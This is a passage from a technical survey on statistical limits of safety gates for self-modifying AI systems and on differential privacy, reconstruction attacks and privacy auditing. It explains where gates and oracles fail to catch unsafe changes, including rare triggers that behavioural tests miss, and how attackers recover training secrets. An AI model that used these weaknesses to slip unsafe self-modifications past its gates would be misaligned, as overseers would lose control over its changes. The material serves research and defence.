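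### Two conditions on an endless series of decisions

At step n the system proposes a change to itself. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

Σ δₙ < ∞ (bounded risk) and Σ TPRₙ = ∞ (unbounded progress).

The probability that the gate ever accepts an unsafe change is at most Σ δₙ. The other sum is the expected number of acceptances when every proposal is safe. If that number is finite, the system almost surely stops changing eventually. Scrivens counts every safe change as progress, whether or not it improves anything.

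A gate that rejects every change keeps the risk at zero but makes no progress. If the gate instead has a constant false-acceptance rate, even one in a million, it violates the risk condition, because a constant rate adds up to infinity over an endless run. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, but not so fast that it stops accepting safe changes.

### The Hölder–Rényi bound

The gate accepts or rejects each proposed change based on some of its features. Let P⁺ be the distribution of these features for safe changes and P⁻ their distribution for unsafe ones, and let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. The true positive rate is the probability of A under P⁺. It equals the average under P⁻ of the ratio P⁺/P⁻ multiplied by an indicator that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

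Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product. For any α > 1, it is at most

(average of (P⁺/P⁻)^α)^(1/α) × (average of the indicator)^(1−1/α).

The average of the indicator under P⁻ is just the false-acceptance rate δₙ. The other factor does not depend on the gate, only on the Rényi divergence of order α between the two distributions. Hence

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α and C = exp(β·D_α(P⁺‖P⁻)).

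Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions with equal variance and means Δ standard deviations apart. Then D_α = αΔ²/2. With Δ = 1 and α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is e. For a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million, the bound limits acceptance of safe changes to at most 0.027%. The best possible classifier accepts 0.0087% at the same error rate.

If the gate tightens according to a power law, δₙ = c/n^p with p > 1, the total risk is finite. The bound then gives TPRₙ ≤ C·c^β/n^(pβ), and these terms have a finite sum whenever pβ > 1. Any α above p/(p − 1) meets this condition, provided the Rényi divergence is finite at that order. Under any such schedule, bounded risk therefore rules out unbounded progress. For example, with Δ = 1 and δₙ = 0.01/n², the false-acceptance rates add up to 0.016 and the true positive rates to at most 0.45, so even if every proposal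 were safe, the expected number of accepted changes in an infinite run would be less than one.

The argument fails for schedules that tighten more slowly. For example, the terms δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, have a finite sum, but the powers δₙ^β have an infinite sum for every β below 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. For bell curves, it does so for any Δ above zero. Its true positive rate exceeds δₙ by a factor that grows roughly like exp(Δ√(2 ln n)), which eventually outgrows every power of ln n, so the sum of the true positive rates diverges. Since the operator chooses the schedule, the theorem rules out a family of schedules rather than classifiers in general.

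A stronger assumption covers every schedule. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, consider gates that test each change on fresh evidence. Suppose no evidence is more than C times as likely under the actual change as under a reference case without improvement. If the gate's false-acceptance rates in the reference case add up to at most δ, then the expected number of acceptances in an infinite run is at most Cδ. This bound doesn't apply to normally distributed evidence, for which the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. For a test with 512 observations, each either +1 or −1, Wu and colleagues get C = 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The number of acceptances is still finite, but the bound is too large to exclude anything in practice.

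### The ceiling over a finite run

Real systems run for a limited number of steps N, with a total risk budget B = Σ δₙ. For bell curves, the Neyman–Pearson test has a true positive rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This curve is concave, so splitting the budget equally between steps is best. The largest expected number of accepted safe changes is therefore

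U*(N, B) = N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

For a million steps and B = 1, each step has a false-acceptance allowance of 10⁻⁶, and Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is −4.753. With Δ = 1, the true positive rate is Φ(−3.753) = 0.0000872, which gives 87 accepted changes. Scrivens compares this Δ = 1 result with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes. The other rows below are calculated from the same formula.

| Separation Δ | Accuracy of the best classifier on equal numbers of safe and unsafe changes | Ceiling for N = 10⁶ and B = 1 |
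|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 52% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 69% | 87 |
| 2 | 84% | 2,900 |
| 3 | 93% | 40,000 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 600,000 |

The ceiling severely restricts a classifier when Δ is below 2, but it reaches the verifier's 500,000 at Δ = 4.75, and at Δ = 5 a classifier could accept more safe changes than the verifier. The ceiling also depends on the budget B. A budget of B = 1 is generous, since a gate that used all of it on a million unsafe proposals would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through. With B = 0.01, the ceiling at Δ = 5 is about 270,000.

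Scrivens calls the ceiling universal because it holds for every risk schedule, but its numerical value depends on the bell curves. Suppose a tenth of safe changes only edit comments in the system's code, and no unsafe changes do. A classifier that accepts only these changes would approve 100,000 in a million safe proposals and no unsafe ones. Scrivens's theorems exclude such cases by assuming that every kind of feature found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones.

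### Separations measured in small systems

The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measured Δ for small neural networks that control simulated robots. Δ was 0.091 for a robot arm, 0.059 for a swimmer and 0.062 for a running robot. At Δ = 0.091, the formula allows 1.6 accepted changes in a million, if the bell-curve model applies.

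These measurements are weak evidence of overlap, because Δ compares only the averages of the two groups. If all safe changes lay close to the original parameters and all unsafe ones lay in a shell around them, the two groups would have the same average and Δ would be zero. Measuring each change's distance from the original parameters would still separate the groups perfectly.

Scrivens also tested eighteen classifier configurations on a controller with 240 parameters, and none met both conditions. Most used fixed thresholds, which give a roughly constant false-acceptance rate and so automatically violate the risk condition. In a separate test on artificial data with Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. These classifiers make many mistakes, but the experiments do not test how much progress a classifier could make if its threshold tightened on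 a slow schedule.

### A verifier that measures distance

Scrivens's alternative starts from parameters θ₀ that an expensive test, the oracle, has found safe on a fixed set of scenarios. Let m be the safety margin, such as the smallest distance between a robot's path and any obstacle. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance x shifts the path by at most Lx. The verifier accepts new parameters θ if

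‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in those scenarios. If L is correct, the false-acceptance rate is zero. For the 240-parameter controller, a margin of 0.326 and an estimated L of 44.57 give a radius of 0.0073.

That radius is very small compared with the changes in the classifier tests, where random changes to this controller had a typical length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius. About 19% of those changes were safe, but the verifier accepted none at that scale. It accepted all 500 after Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller, but a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well there. The figure of 500,000 also depends on changes small enough for half of them to fall within the radius. It is a count of accepted changes and doesn't measure how much each one improves the system.

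Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, training 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity on held-out text stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. All 50 random changes inside the radius were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it. The verifier therefore accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, a true positive rate of 35.2%. With no failures in 50 trials, the unsafe rate inside the radius could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so the zero false-acceptance rate depends on the Lipschitz constant and not on this sample.

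The constant L was not proven but estimated from random probes of the model and multiplied by a safety factor of five. With L = 0.168 and a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. All eight unsafe changes were at distances more than 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low, because every change within that distance should have been safe. Inside the capped radius, perplexity rose by at most 0.05, so the accepted changes had almost no effect on the measure of safety.

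### Proof or better evidence?

Scrivens proves that a classifier with no false acceptances must reject every safe change if the distributions of safe and unsafe changes overlap, and concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. But the distance verifier is also a rule that maps parameters to "accept" or "reject", so the theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe changes overlapped in the quantity it uses.

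Safe and unsafe controllers do not overlap in the full parameters. On a fixed set of scenarios with a deterministic test, any set of parameters is either safe or unsafe, so the total variation distance between the two groups is 1. Overlap appears when a gate compresses the parameters. One set of classifiers used only 13 features computed from the 240 parameters, including the sizes of weight matrices and the average parameter value. A safe controller and an unsafe one can have the same values for all 13. By the data-processing inequality, such compression can never make the groups easier to separate.

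Access to all the parameters removes the converse bound, but in practice it was not enough for the classifiers. Scrivens gave several of them all 240 parameters and 1,000 labelled examples. A deep network classified its training examples perfectly, but in the test its false-acceptance rates still added up to 52 and its true positive rates to 66. The theorem does not explain this failure, because the network had complete evidence. It had not learned where the boundary between safe and unsafe parameters lies, which in Xu's terms for monitors is missing knowledge rather than irreducible error.

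The verifier also compresses its input, and further than the classifiers do, since it reduces the parameters to one number. It succeeds because the safety margin and the Lipschitz constant show in advance that this number matters and where to set the threshold. The proof supplies this information, which the trained classifiers lacked, and a classifier that had it could apply the same rule.

This knowledge applies only inside the ball, so the oracle has to test the new parameters when the system reaches the edge. Scrivens derived Lipschitz constants by proof for four transformers, from a toy model to one the size of Qwen-7B. The resulting balls were large enough for only 2 to 12 training steps. Estimated constants allow larger balls but can fail. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the chain of balls produced no false acceptances in four of five runs. The other run had six in 400 checks.

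In a run with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier approved 158 of 200 training steps by distance alone, and the other 42 passed an oracle of ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, 20 of 49 oracle checks failed, and the final model did not meet the safety criterion. The verifier saves oracle calls, but it cannot be more reliable than the oracle. For language models the oracle is a behavioural test, so it can miss rare triggers.

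### Gates that collect more evidence

A gate can also avoid the ceiling by running more tests on each candidate, which requires neither a proof nor access to the parameters. Suppose each test result follows a bell curve, with a separation Δ of 0.1 between safe and unsafe changes. Separation grows with the square root of the number of independent results, so 2,500 of them raise Δ to 5.

Wu and colleagues use this approach to decide whether a change improves an average score. They allow the k-th test a false-acceptance probability αₖ, and these probabilities add up to at most a chosen budget. For a true gain μ, a simple test on scores between 0 and 1 accepts the change with a probability of at least 1 − b if the number of fresh observations exceeds

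(2/μ²)·(√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/b))².

With αₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1)), a gain of 0.1 and b = 0.1, the first attempt needs about 2,400 observations and the millionth about 9,900. This modest increase in observations keeps the acceptance rate at 90% and the total risk below 5%. The certificate covers only the average score, so it provides little information about rare disasters.

Without more evidence, acceptance rates fall quickly. With at most 512 observations of +1 or −1 and a gain of 0.1, Wu and colleagues calculate that no test can accept the change more than 62% of the time at the first attempt, 14.6% at the tenth and 4% at the fortieth. Gains also shrink as a system approaches a perfect score, and halving the gain quadruples the number of observations in the formula.

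Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a ceiling from such measurement errors. Their validation rule requires gains on failed tasks to outweigh the largest permitted change d on tasks the agent already handles. With a failure rate Z and a total evaluation error e, the rule cannot validate improvements once the agent's average score reaches 1 − (1 − Z)d − e. For Z = 0.05, d = 0.02 and e = 0.03, the ceiling is 0.951. Measuring each candidate's actual losses allows further progress, so the ceiling applies to this rule and is not a converse bound on all validation rules.

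*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measures how much a lifetime risk budget restricts self-improvement in practice. In question-answering and programming tasks, agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, using 200 validation examples. Two gates limited the probability of ever accepting a bad update. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. A greedy gate, which installs any update with a higher validation score, raised performance by an average of 23.6 percentage points, but 45.6% of the updates it accepted were not improvements.

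Gao and colleagues' own gate limits the expected proportion of bad updates among those accepted, so each acceptance makes room for a later one. Of the updates it accepted, 2.8% were not improvements, and the average gain was 24.8 points. This approach is reasonable if a bad update loses a few points and the operator can reverse it, but not if a single unsafe change could do irreversible harm, because a fixed proportion allows more bad updates as more updates are accepted.

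The guarantee also tolerates small losses. In these experiments, an update counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, so five successive updates could each lower it by 9 points without counting as errors. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this gradual decline, known as "bio-creep" in drug trials. The decline occurred regularly in that paper's simulations when approval policies had no guarantee on error rates. It barely appeared in Gao and colleagues' runs, where the largest drop in performance averaged 0.05 points.

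## Recovering private training data, and auditing privacy claims

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text. *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (Mukherjee and Lokam, 2023) describes how researchers in 2021 extracted personal details and 128-bit identifiers from them, including sequences that occurred only once in the training data. The guesser here is an attacker, so a converse bound is good for safety. Such bounds usually start from differential privacy.

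### Differential privacy

Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(the model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the model trained on D′ is in S).

At ε = 0 the record has no influence. At ε = 1 it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. Practical algorithms usually satisfy a relaxed version that adds a small probability δ, often 10⁻⁵, to the right-hand side.

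The Rényi version instead caps the Rényi divergence, requiring D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ε, where P and Q are the distributions of models trained on D and D′. Since this divergence never decreases with its order α, an algorithm that meets the original definition also meets the Rényi version with the same ε at every order. The reverse does not hold. At order 1, for example, the cap applies only to the average of log(P/Q), so rare outcomes may still reveal a great deal.

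Developers usually obtain these guarantees with DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, and each of its steps adds up corrections computed from individual records. DP-SGD clips each record's correction to a maximum size and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

The definition directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. If the record had a 50% chance of being there, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. Mukherjee and Lokam note that values between 2 and 4 are treated as sufficiently private in most practical deployments. Those values only weakly limit membership inference, but recovering a record's contents is harder than finding out whether it was in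 the data.

### The reconstruction game

Guo and colleagues describe the harder task as a game. The attacker knows every training record except one, and may know part of that one too. The unknown part, such as an identity number, has M possible values with probabilities p₁, …, p_M. The true value is drawn at random with these probabilities, the developer trains the model, and the attacker examines the model and guesses the value. Only an exact match counts, so if the person is 49, guessing 50 is as wrong as guessing 40. Where near misses matter, the analysis has to use broader categories such as age ranges.

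An attacker who never sees the model can still name the most probable value and be right with probability p*. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's advantage,

(probability of a correct guess − p*) / (1 − p*),

which is 0 for an attacker who learns nothing from the model and 1 for one who always succeeds.

Let X be the secret and Y the model. Differential privacy provides the upper limit on I(X;Y) that the bound requires. The mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of models given a particular secret and the overall distribution of models. The overall distribution is a mixture of M components, one for each possible secret. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from the mixture is at most the average divergence from its components. The Rényi condition at order 1 limits each of these divergences to at most ε, so I(X;Y) ≤ ε.

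Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on the attacker. If t is the probability of a wrong guess, then

h(t) + t ln(M − 1) ≥ H(X) − ε.

A computer can find the smallest t that satisfies this inequality, and the advantage is then at most (1 − t − p*)/(1 − p*). If ε is at least H(X), the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative, so t = 0 satisfies it and the bound on the advantage is 1, which is vacuous.

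For a uniform secret with M possible values, H(X) is ln M, and the attacker's success rate is at most roughly (ε + ln 2)/ln M. The tolerable ε therefore grows with ln M, since the same leak reveals a smaller share of a longer secret.

A direct argument from the original definition gives a stronger limit. Whatever model the attacker sees, each of the other M − 1 secrets would have produced it with at least e^−ε times the probability that the true secret would. By Bayes' rule, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + M − 1). The table shows the largest ε for which each argument proves that the attacker's success rate is at most 50%.

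| Secret | Possible values M | ε at order 1, through Fano's inequality | ε in the original definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal digit | 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| One word or word fragment from GPT-2's vocabulary | 50,256 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Ten-digit number | 10¹⁰ | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| 128-bit identifier | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 43.7 | 88.7 |

The last two columns differ because an order-1 cap of 11.5 nats allows a model to print the whole ten-digit number half the time, while the original definition with ε = 11.5 limits any attacker to about one success in 100,000.

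### Measured attacks

Guo and colleagues first tested the bound on randomised response, a survey technique in which a respondent gives the true answer with probability 1 − q and otherwise picks an answer at random. They simulated the best attacker 100,000 times with ten equally likely values. When they used the exact mutual information, the Fano bound equalled the attacker's advantage. This is because, given the reported answer, all the other values are equally likely, which is the condition for equality in Fano's inequality.

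The bound no longer matches the attacker's true advantage when ε replaces the exact mutual information. For q = 0.5, the true advantage is 0.5 and the mechanism leaks 0.63 nats. Using the mechanism's order-1 parameter, 1.20, as the cap on leakage raises the bound to 0.72. Its ε in the original definition is 2.40, which makes the bound vacuous because the secret contains only 2.30 nats.

In the second experiment, a linear model predicted patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the attacker tried to infer which of three variants of a gene one patient had. The attacker knew all the other patients' records and everything else about the target. Guo and colleagues protected the model by adding Gaussian noise to its parameters. With a noise level of 0.1, the bound on the advantage was close to 0.1, and none of three attacks exceeded it. Always guessing the most common variant would be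 right 36.7% of the time, and the bound limits the attacker to about 43%. The noise increased the model's prediction error only moderately.

At that noise level ε was about 2, which would normally suggest much weaker protection. Guo and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.1 by bounding the mutual information from the distances between the three models that the three gene variants would have produced. An advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a leak of about 0.016 nats. Using ε to cap the leakage at 2 nats would have given a vacuous bound, because the gene variant contains only 1.09 nats of uncertainty. The calculation is specific to this dataset and this way of adding noise, and an operator who knows only ε cannot repeat it.

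In the third experiment, Guo and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2 on one sentence giving a credit card number, which they replaced with a token drawn at random from the 50,256 in the vocabulary. The attacker compared each token's log-likelihood before and after training and guessed the one that had risen most. At an order-1 ε of 6, the inequality above bounds the attacker's advantage at about 0.62. A generalised form of Fano's inequality, which uses Rényi divergences of other orders, lowers the bound to just under 0.5 at an order of about 1.3. Over 1,000 repetitions, the attack's advantage was considerably lower than the bound. They suspect that the gap comes from the generic step from ε to mutual information, although a better attack might also close part of it.

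### Is ε = 23 safe for a ten-digit secret?

To illustrate the growth with ln M, Guo and colleagues state that the advantage in membership inference at ε = 1 equals the advantage in reconstructing a ten-digit number at ε ≈ 23. But their own algorithm gives a bound of 1 in both cases, so the two bounds agree only because both are vacuous. Membership has two possible values and therefore 0.69 nats of uncertainty, less than the permitted leak of 1 nat. The ten-digit number has 23.03 nats of uncertainty, and ε = ln M permits a leak of exactly that size.

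The example does work for the original definition of differential privacy, where the direct argument limits the advantage to 0.46 for membership at ε = 1 and 0.50 for the number at ε = 23.03. Randomised response reaches both limits. A developer who wants to rely on a value as high as 23 therefore needs a guarantee that covers every outcome. For DP-SGD, which satisfies the relaxed version, the calculation would also have to include δ.

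Both figures also assume that all ten-digit numbers are equally likely. If a secret is not uniformly distributed, H(X) falls below ln M and the guarantee weakens. Suppose half of all customers choose their four-digit PIN from ten popular ones, and the other half choose evenly from the rest. H(X) is then 6.4 nats, compared with 9.2 for a uniform PIN. A leakage cap of 4 nats limits an attacker's success rate to 51% if PINs are uniform but only to 79% if they are skewed this way, although guessing a popular PIN without seeing the model would succeed just 5% of the time. If the attacker already knows the secret, no training method can protect it.

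The game also gives the attacker only one model. If the developer retrains on the same records and releases several versions, the leaks add up. For a ten-digit number and an order-1 ε of 2 per model, the limit on the attacker's success is about 10% after one release and 88% after ten, and after twelve the bound is vacuous. Mukherjee and Lokam approach this from the other side and prove how many independently trained models an attacker needs for an accurate reconstruction. For ε-differential privacy the number is at least of the order of

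ln(diam²/β²) / ln((e^ε + 1)/2),

where β is the permitted error and diam is the largest possible distance between two records. For ε = 1 and an error of one thousandth of that distance, the ratio is about 22. They also show that this rate is the best provable one up to constant factors.

### PAC privacy

Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, however unlikely, and computing how much one record can change an algorithm's output is intractable in general. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2023) instead assume that the data X come from a stated distribution, which the attacker also knows. They call a release M(X) private if no attacker can achieve a chosen goal, such as identifying one record, with more than a chosen probability.

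Let s₀ be the best success rate without the release and s the success rate with it. Their central theorem is

s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X)).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one for success with the release and one for success without it. Xiao and Devadas prove the theorem by comparing the real situation with one where the attacker receives an output unrelated to X. The KL divergence between these two situations is the mutual information. Whether the attacker succeeds is computed from the data and the output, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the coins is at most the mutual information. When the goal is to name one of M equally likely values, the theorem is Fano's inequality.

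With a prior success rate of 1% and a leak of 1 nat, the attacker's success rate is at most 36%. The limit for a single record is lower if the leak concerns many records that the algorithm treats alike, because the leak is divided among them. For 50 independent records and the same total leak, the limit for each record is 6%.

An operator can enforce the cap without analysing the algorithm. They run it on many simulated datasets, measure how much the outputs vary, and add Gaussian noise in proportion. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the standard formula for the leak under this noise is exact only when the noisy output is itself Gaussian, and otherwise overestimates the leak. Suppose the output is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives a leak of 2.3 nats, although a fair coin toss contains only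 0.69. The overestimate doesn't weaken privacy, but it makes the operator add more noise than necessary.

The guarantee depends on the stated distribution being accurate. Few operators know the true distribution of their customers' records, but they can create a known distribution by training on a random half of the data, which gives each record a 50% chance of being included.

### A million private predictions

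Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) apply this in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* to a company that keeps its model secret and only answers queries. The company forms 128 random subsets of its data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. It secretly selects one model to answer all queries. For every query, it also runs the other 127 models and adds noise to the answer based on how much the models' outputs differ.

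An attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers. The company therefore tracks what an ideal attacker would believe about the selected subset after each answer, and calibrates the noise to those beliefs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the leaks then add up, so T queries that each leak at most b nats leak at most bT nats in total. The company must use the same subset for every query. If it drew a new one each time, nearly every record would soon have been used at least once. An attacker could then answer "yes" for every record and almost always be right, so the bound would be vacuous.

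The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, after a million queries.

| Permitted leak per query (nats) | Total (nats) | Bound on membership success | Success of the attack | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 244 | 100% | 100% | 88.4% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 15 | 100% | 64.9% | 87.9% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.95 | 100% | 52.5% | 87.8% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 0.06 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 87.8% |
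| 2⁻³² | 0.0002 | 51.1% | 49.9% | 87.8% |

The bound becomes vacuous once the total reaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It therefore rules out nothing in the second and third rows, even though the attack is far from perfect there. The attack makes the best possible use of the answers, but it drew its queries at random from the data pool. An attacker who chose more revealing queries might do better, although finding the most revealing sequence is computationally intractable.

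Accuracy hardly changes as the permitted leak shrinks by a factor of a million. A model trained on all the data without any protection reaches 97.4%. When all 128 models agree on an image, the answer contains no information about the selected subset and needs no noise. Noise reduces accuracy on images where the models disagree. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer examples of each, the models disagree more often, and accuracy falls from 84.0% to 56.1% at the strictest setting.

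Zhu and colleagues equate the bound of 51.1% with differential privacy at ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The two guarantees allow the same success rate in membership inference, but they are not interchangeable. A service that published the identity of its training subset with probability one in 21,000, and otherwise revealed nothing, would stay within the same total of 0.0002 nats. But it would violate the differential privacy guarantee, because δ limits the probability of such a disclosure to one in 100,000.

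A company can also use the private answers as labels to train a second model, then publish that model. Zhu and colleagues trained one on 210,000 answers for public images, and it reached 91.9% accuracy with a membership bound of 50.5%. Anyone can query the second model without limit, because further processing of the answers cannot leak more about the original data.

### Auditing as sending bits through a noisy channel

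All these guarantees assume that the software does what the proof describes. In practice, programmers have added too little noise, mishandled random seeds and analysed algorithms wrongly. Auditors therefore test privacy claims by attacking the system. If a model is ε-differentially private with ε = 1, nobody can guess whether a record was in the training data correctly more than 73% of the time, so an auditor who does significantly better has refuted the claim. Limits on audits are bad for safety, because a weak audit lets broken privacy software pass.

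A traditional audit trains hundreds or thousands of models, half of them with an added test record called a canary. This takes far too much computation for a large model. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then uses it to guess which canaries were included. The auditor may abstain on difficult canaries.

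Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, observe that this is a communication problem. The coin tosses are the message, training is a noisy channel and the guesses are the received message. Differential privacy limits how much information the channel can carry. At ε = 1, it carries at most 0.16 bits per toss, and the guesser is wrong at least 26.9% of the time. At ε = 4, the minimum error rate is 1.8%.

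The auditor uses this limit in reverse, to infer a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses. Suppose 731 of 1,000 guesses are correct, the highest rate that ε = 1 permits on average. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.88. With 800 correct guesses, the lower bound would be 1.25, which would refute a claim of ε = 1. An audit cannot confirm a claim, because a low score may only mean that the attack was poor.

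Xiang and colleagues prove that auditing with a single run is limited by what they call interference. Several canaries may affect the same part of the model, so that a guess about one of them depends on the coin tosses for the others. No guesser who answers for every canary can then reach the minimum error rate, and the audit underestimates ε. The errors also become correlated, so adding canaries does less to reduce statistical uncertainty. They conclude that a single run is sufficient only if the algorithm draws at least as many independent noise values as there are canaries. An algorithm that adds noise to a million coordinates can accommodate a million canaries, one in each, but the auditor has to run an algorithm many times if it releases only a single noisy average.

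Where the condition held, Xiang and colleagues' method gave lower bounds close to the true values for randomised response and for mechanisms that add Gaussian or Laplace noise to each coordinate. Steinke's method gave weaker bounds for Gaussian noise because it describes privacy by a single pair of ε and δ, while Xiang and colleagues use the whole curve of achievable false-alarm and missed-detection rates. For Laplace noise and randomised response, their method needed about a tenth as many canaries as Steinke's. On DP-SGD with 10,000 canaries, neither method reached the claimed value.

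They also audited a published variant of DP-SGD with a known error. The correct procedure clips each record's correction and then divides by the batch size. The variant divided first, which let each record affect the result far more than the noise was meant to hide. Their audit refuted the privacy claim at every setting they tried, while the older method detected the violation only when the claimed ε was small.

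### What one run cannot reveal

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) shows exactly how well the best possible one-run auditor can do. It illustrates the obstacles to one-run auditing with three algorithms that pass such an audit but are not differentially private for any ε.

One of them publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns the coin toss for that canary and has to guess the others, so with many guesses the success rate approaches 50%. Another publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise nothing. The best success rate is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% for p = 0.01, because a single run will almost always publish nothing. The last publishes only whether the number of canaries included is odd or even. Differential privacy is meant to protect even against someone who knows all the tosses but one, and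 that person could deduce the remaining toss with certainty. The auditor knows none of the tosses, so the published result reveals nothing about any individual toss.

For each canary, let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of the observed output's probability if the canary was included to its probability if it was not, with all other tosses unknown. An auditor who must make k guesses does best by choosing the k canaries with the largest |ℓ|, and the expected success rate is the average of e^|ℓ|/(1 + e^|ℓ|) over them. The estimate of ε can therefore approach the true value only if the number of canaries with |ℓ| close to ε grows without limit. An algorithm that processes each record separately meets this condition, but the three examples do not.

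Keinan and colleagues measured the shortfall on DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 training steps and a claimed ε of 2. The auditor could insert arbitrary corrections and observe every intermediate model, the most favourable conditions considered for such audits. With one canary per coordinate and 100 guesses, the average lower bound on ε was 0.49. Sample size explains only part of the gap between 0.49 and 2, because an auditor with the highest success rate that ε = 2 permits, 88 correct guesses in 100, would have certified a lower bound of about 1.46.

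With eight canaries per coordinate, the average rose to 0.62. Xiang and colleagues had called avoiding interference an "unquestioned design principle", but their argument assumes that the auditor guesses for every canary. If the auditor may abstain, extra canaries provide more extreme cases to choose from, and up to a point this outweighs the interference. Keinan and colleagues also propose showing the auditor the result of each coin toss after the guess, and they prove that the resulting lower bounds remain valid. In a simplified test with one training step, this adaptive audit kept improving as they added canaries, while the ordinary audit got worse beyond five per coordinate.

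*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower bounds close to the true values for several common mechanisms, even when the guesses depend on one another. Its analysis accounts for the auditor releasing only the most confident guesses, which are a ranked selection rather than a random sample. This is compatible with the impossibility results, which concern what the output contains. The algorithm that publishes only "odd" or "even" gives the auditor no information about any single toss, however well the guesses are analyzed.

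Some published audits err in the opposite direction by reporting a lower bound that is too high. An auditor must decide how strong the evidence has to be before guessing that a canary was included, and may try many thresholds and report only the best result. If an auditor tried ten thresholds on independent data, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one lower bound would exceed the true ε could be as high as 40%. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this practice in several earlier audits, including some single-run audits, where the auditor chooses the number of guesses in the same way. When they recalculated the results with standard corrections, such as requiring higher confidence for each threshold or choosing the threshold on separate data, the valid lower bounds were 5% to 93% smaller than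 the published ones. Without correction, the audits contradicted correct privacy guarantees up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits were so loose that even an inflated lower bound stayed below the claimed ε. In a tighter audit, the inflated bound could exceed the claimed ε and lead a regulator to accuse a company whose software is correct.

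## Why accurate learning can require memorising training data

A developer can set the privacy cap on a model as low as they like, but a very low cap may reduce the model's accuracy. Researchers have proved that, for some tasks, every accurate learner must store a lot of information about individual training examples, including details that are useless for prediction. These bounds are bad for safety because the defender here is a developer who wants a model to be both accurate and private.

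### Excess memorisation

Every useful model contains information about its training data. A model trained on English text learns which words are common, for example, but anyone who already knew English could have predicted that. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, therefore measure what a model M reveals about its dataset X to an observer who already knows the distribution P of the examples:

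excess memorisation = I(X;M|P) = I(X;M) − I(M;P).

The two forms are equal because the model learns about P only through X. Subtracting I(M;P) removes the general patterns that make the model useful. The remaining information is specific to this sample, such as its noise and irrelevant details.

A learner that already knew P could ignore the data and output the best classifier, with no excess memorisation. In the tasks below, the learner knows the process that generates P, but not P itself.

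### Categories with a single example

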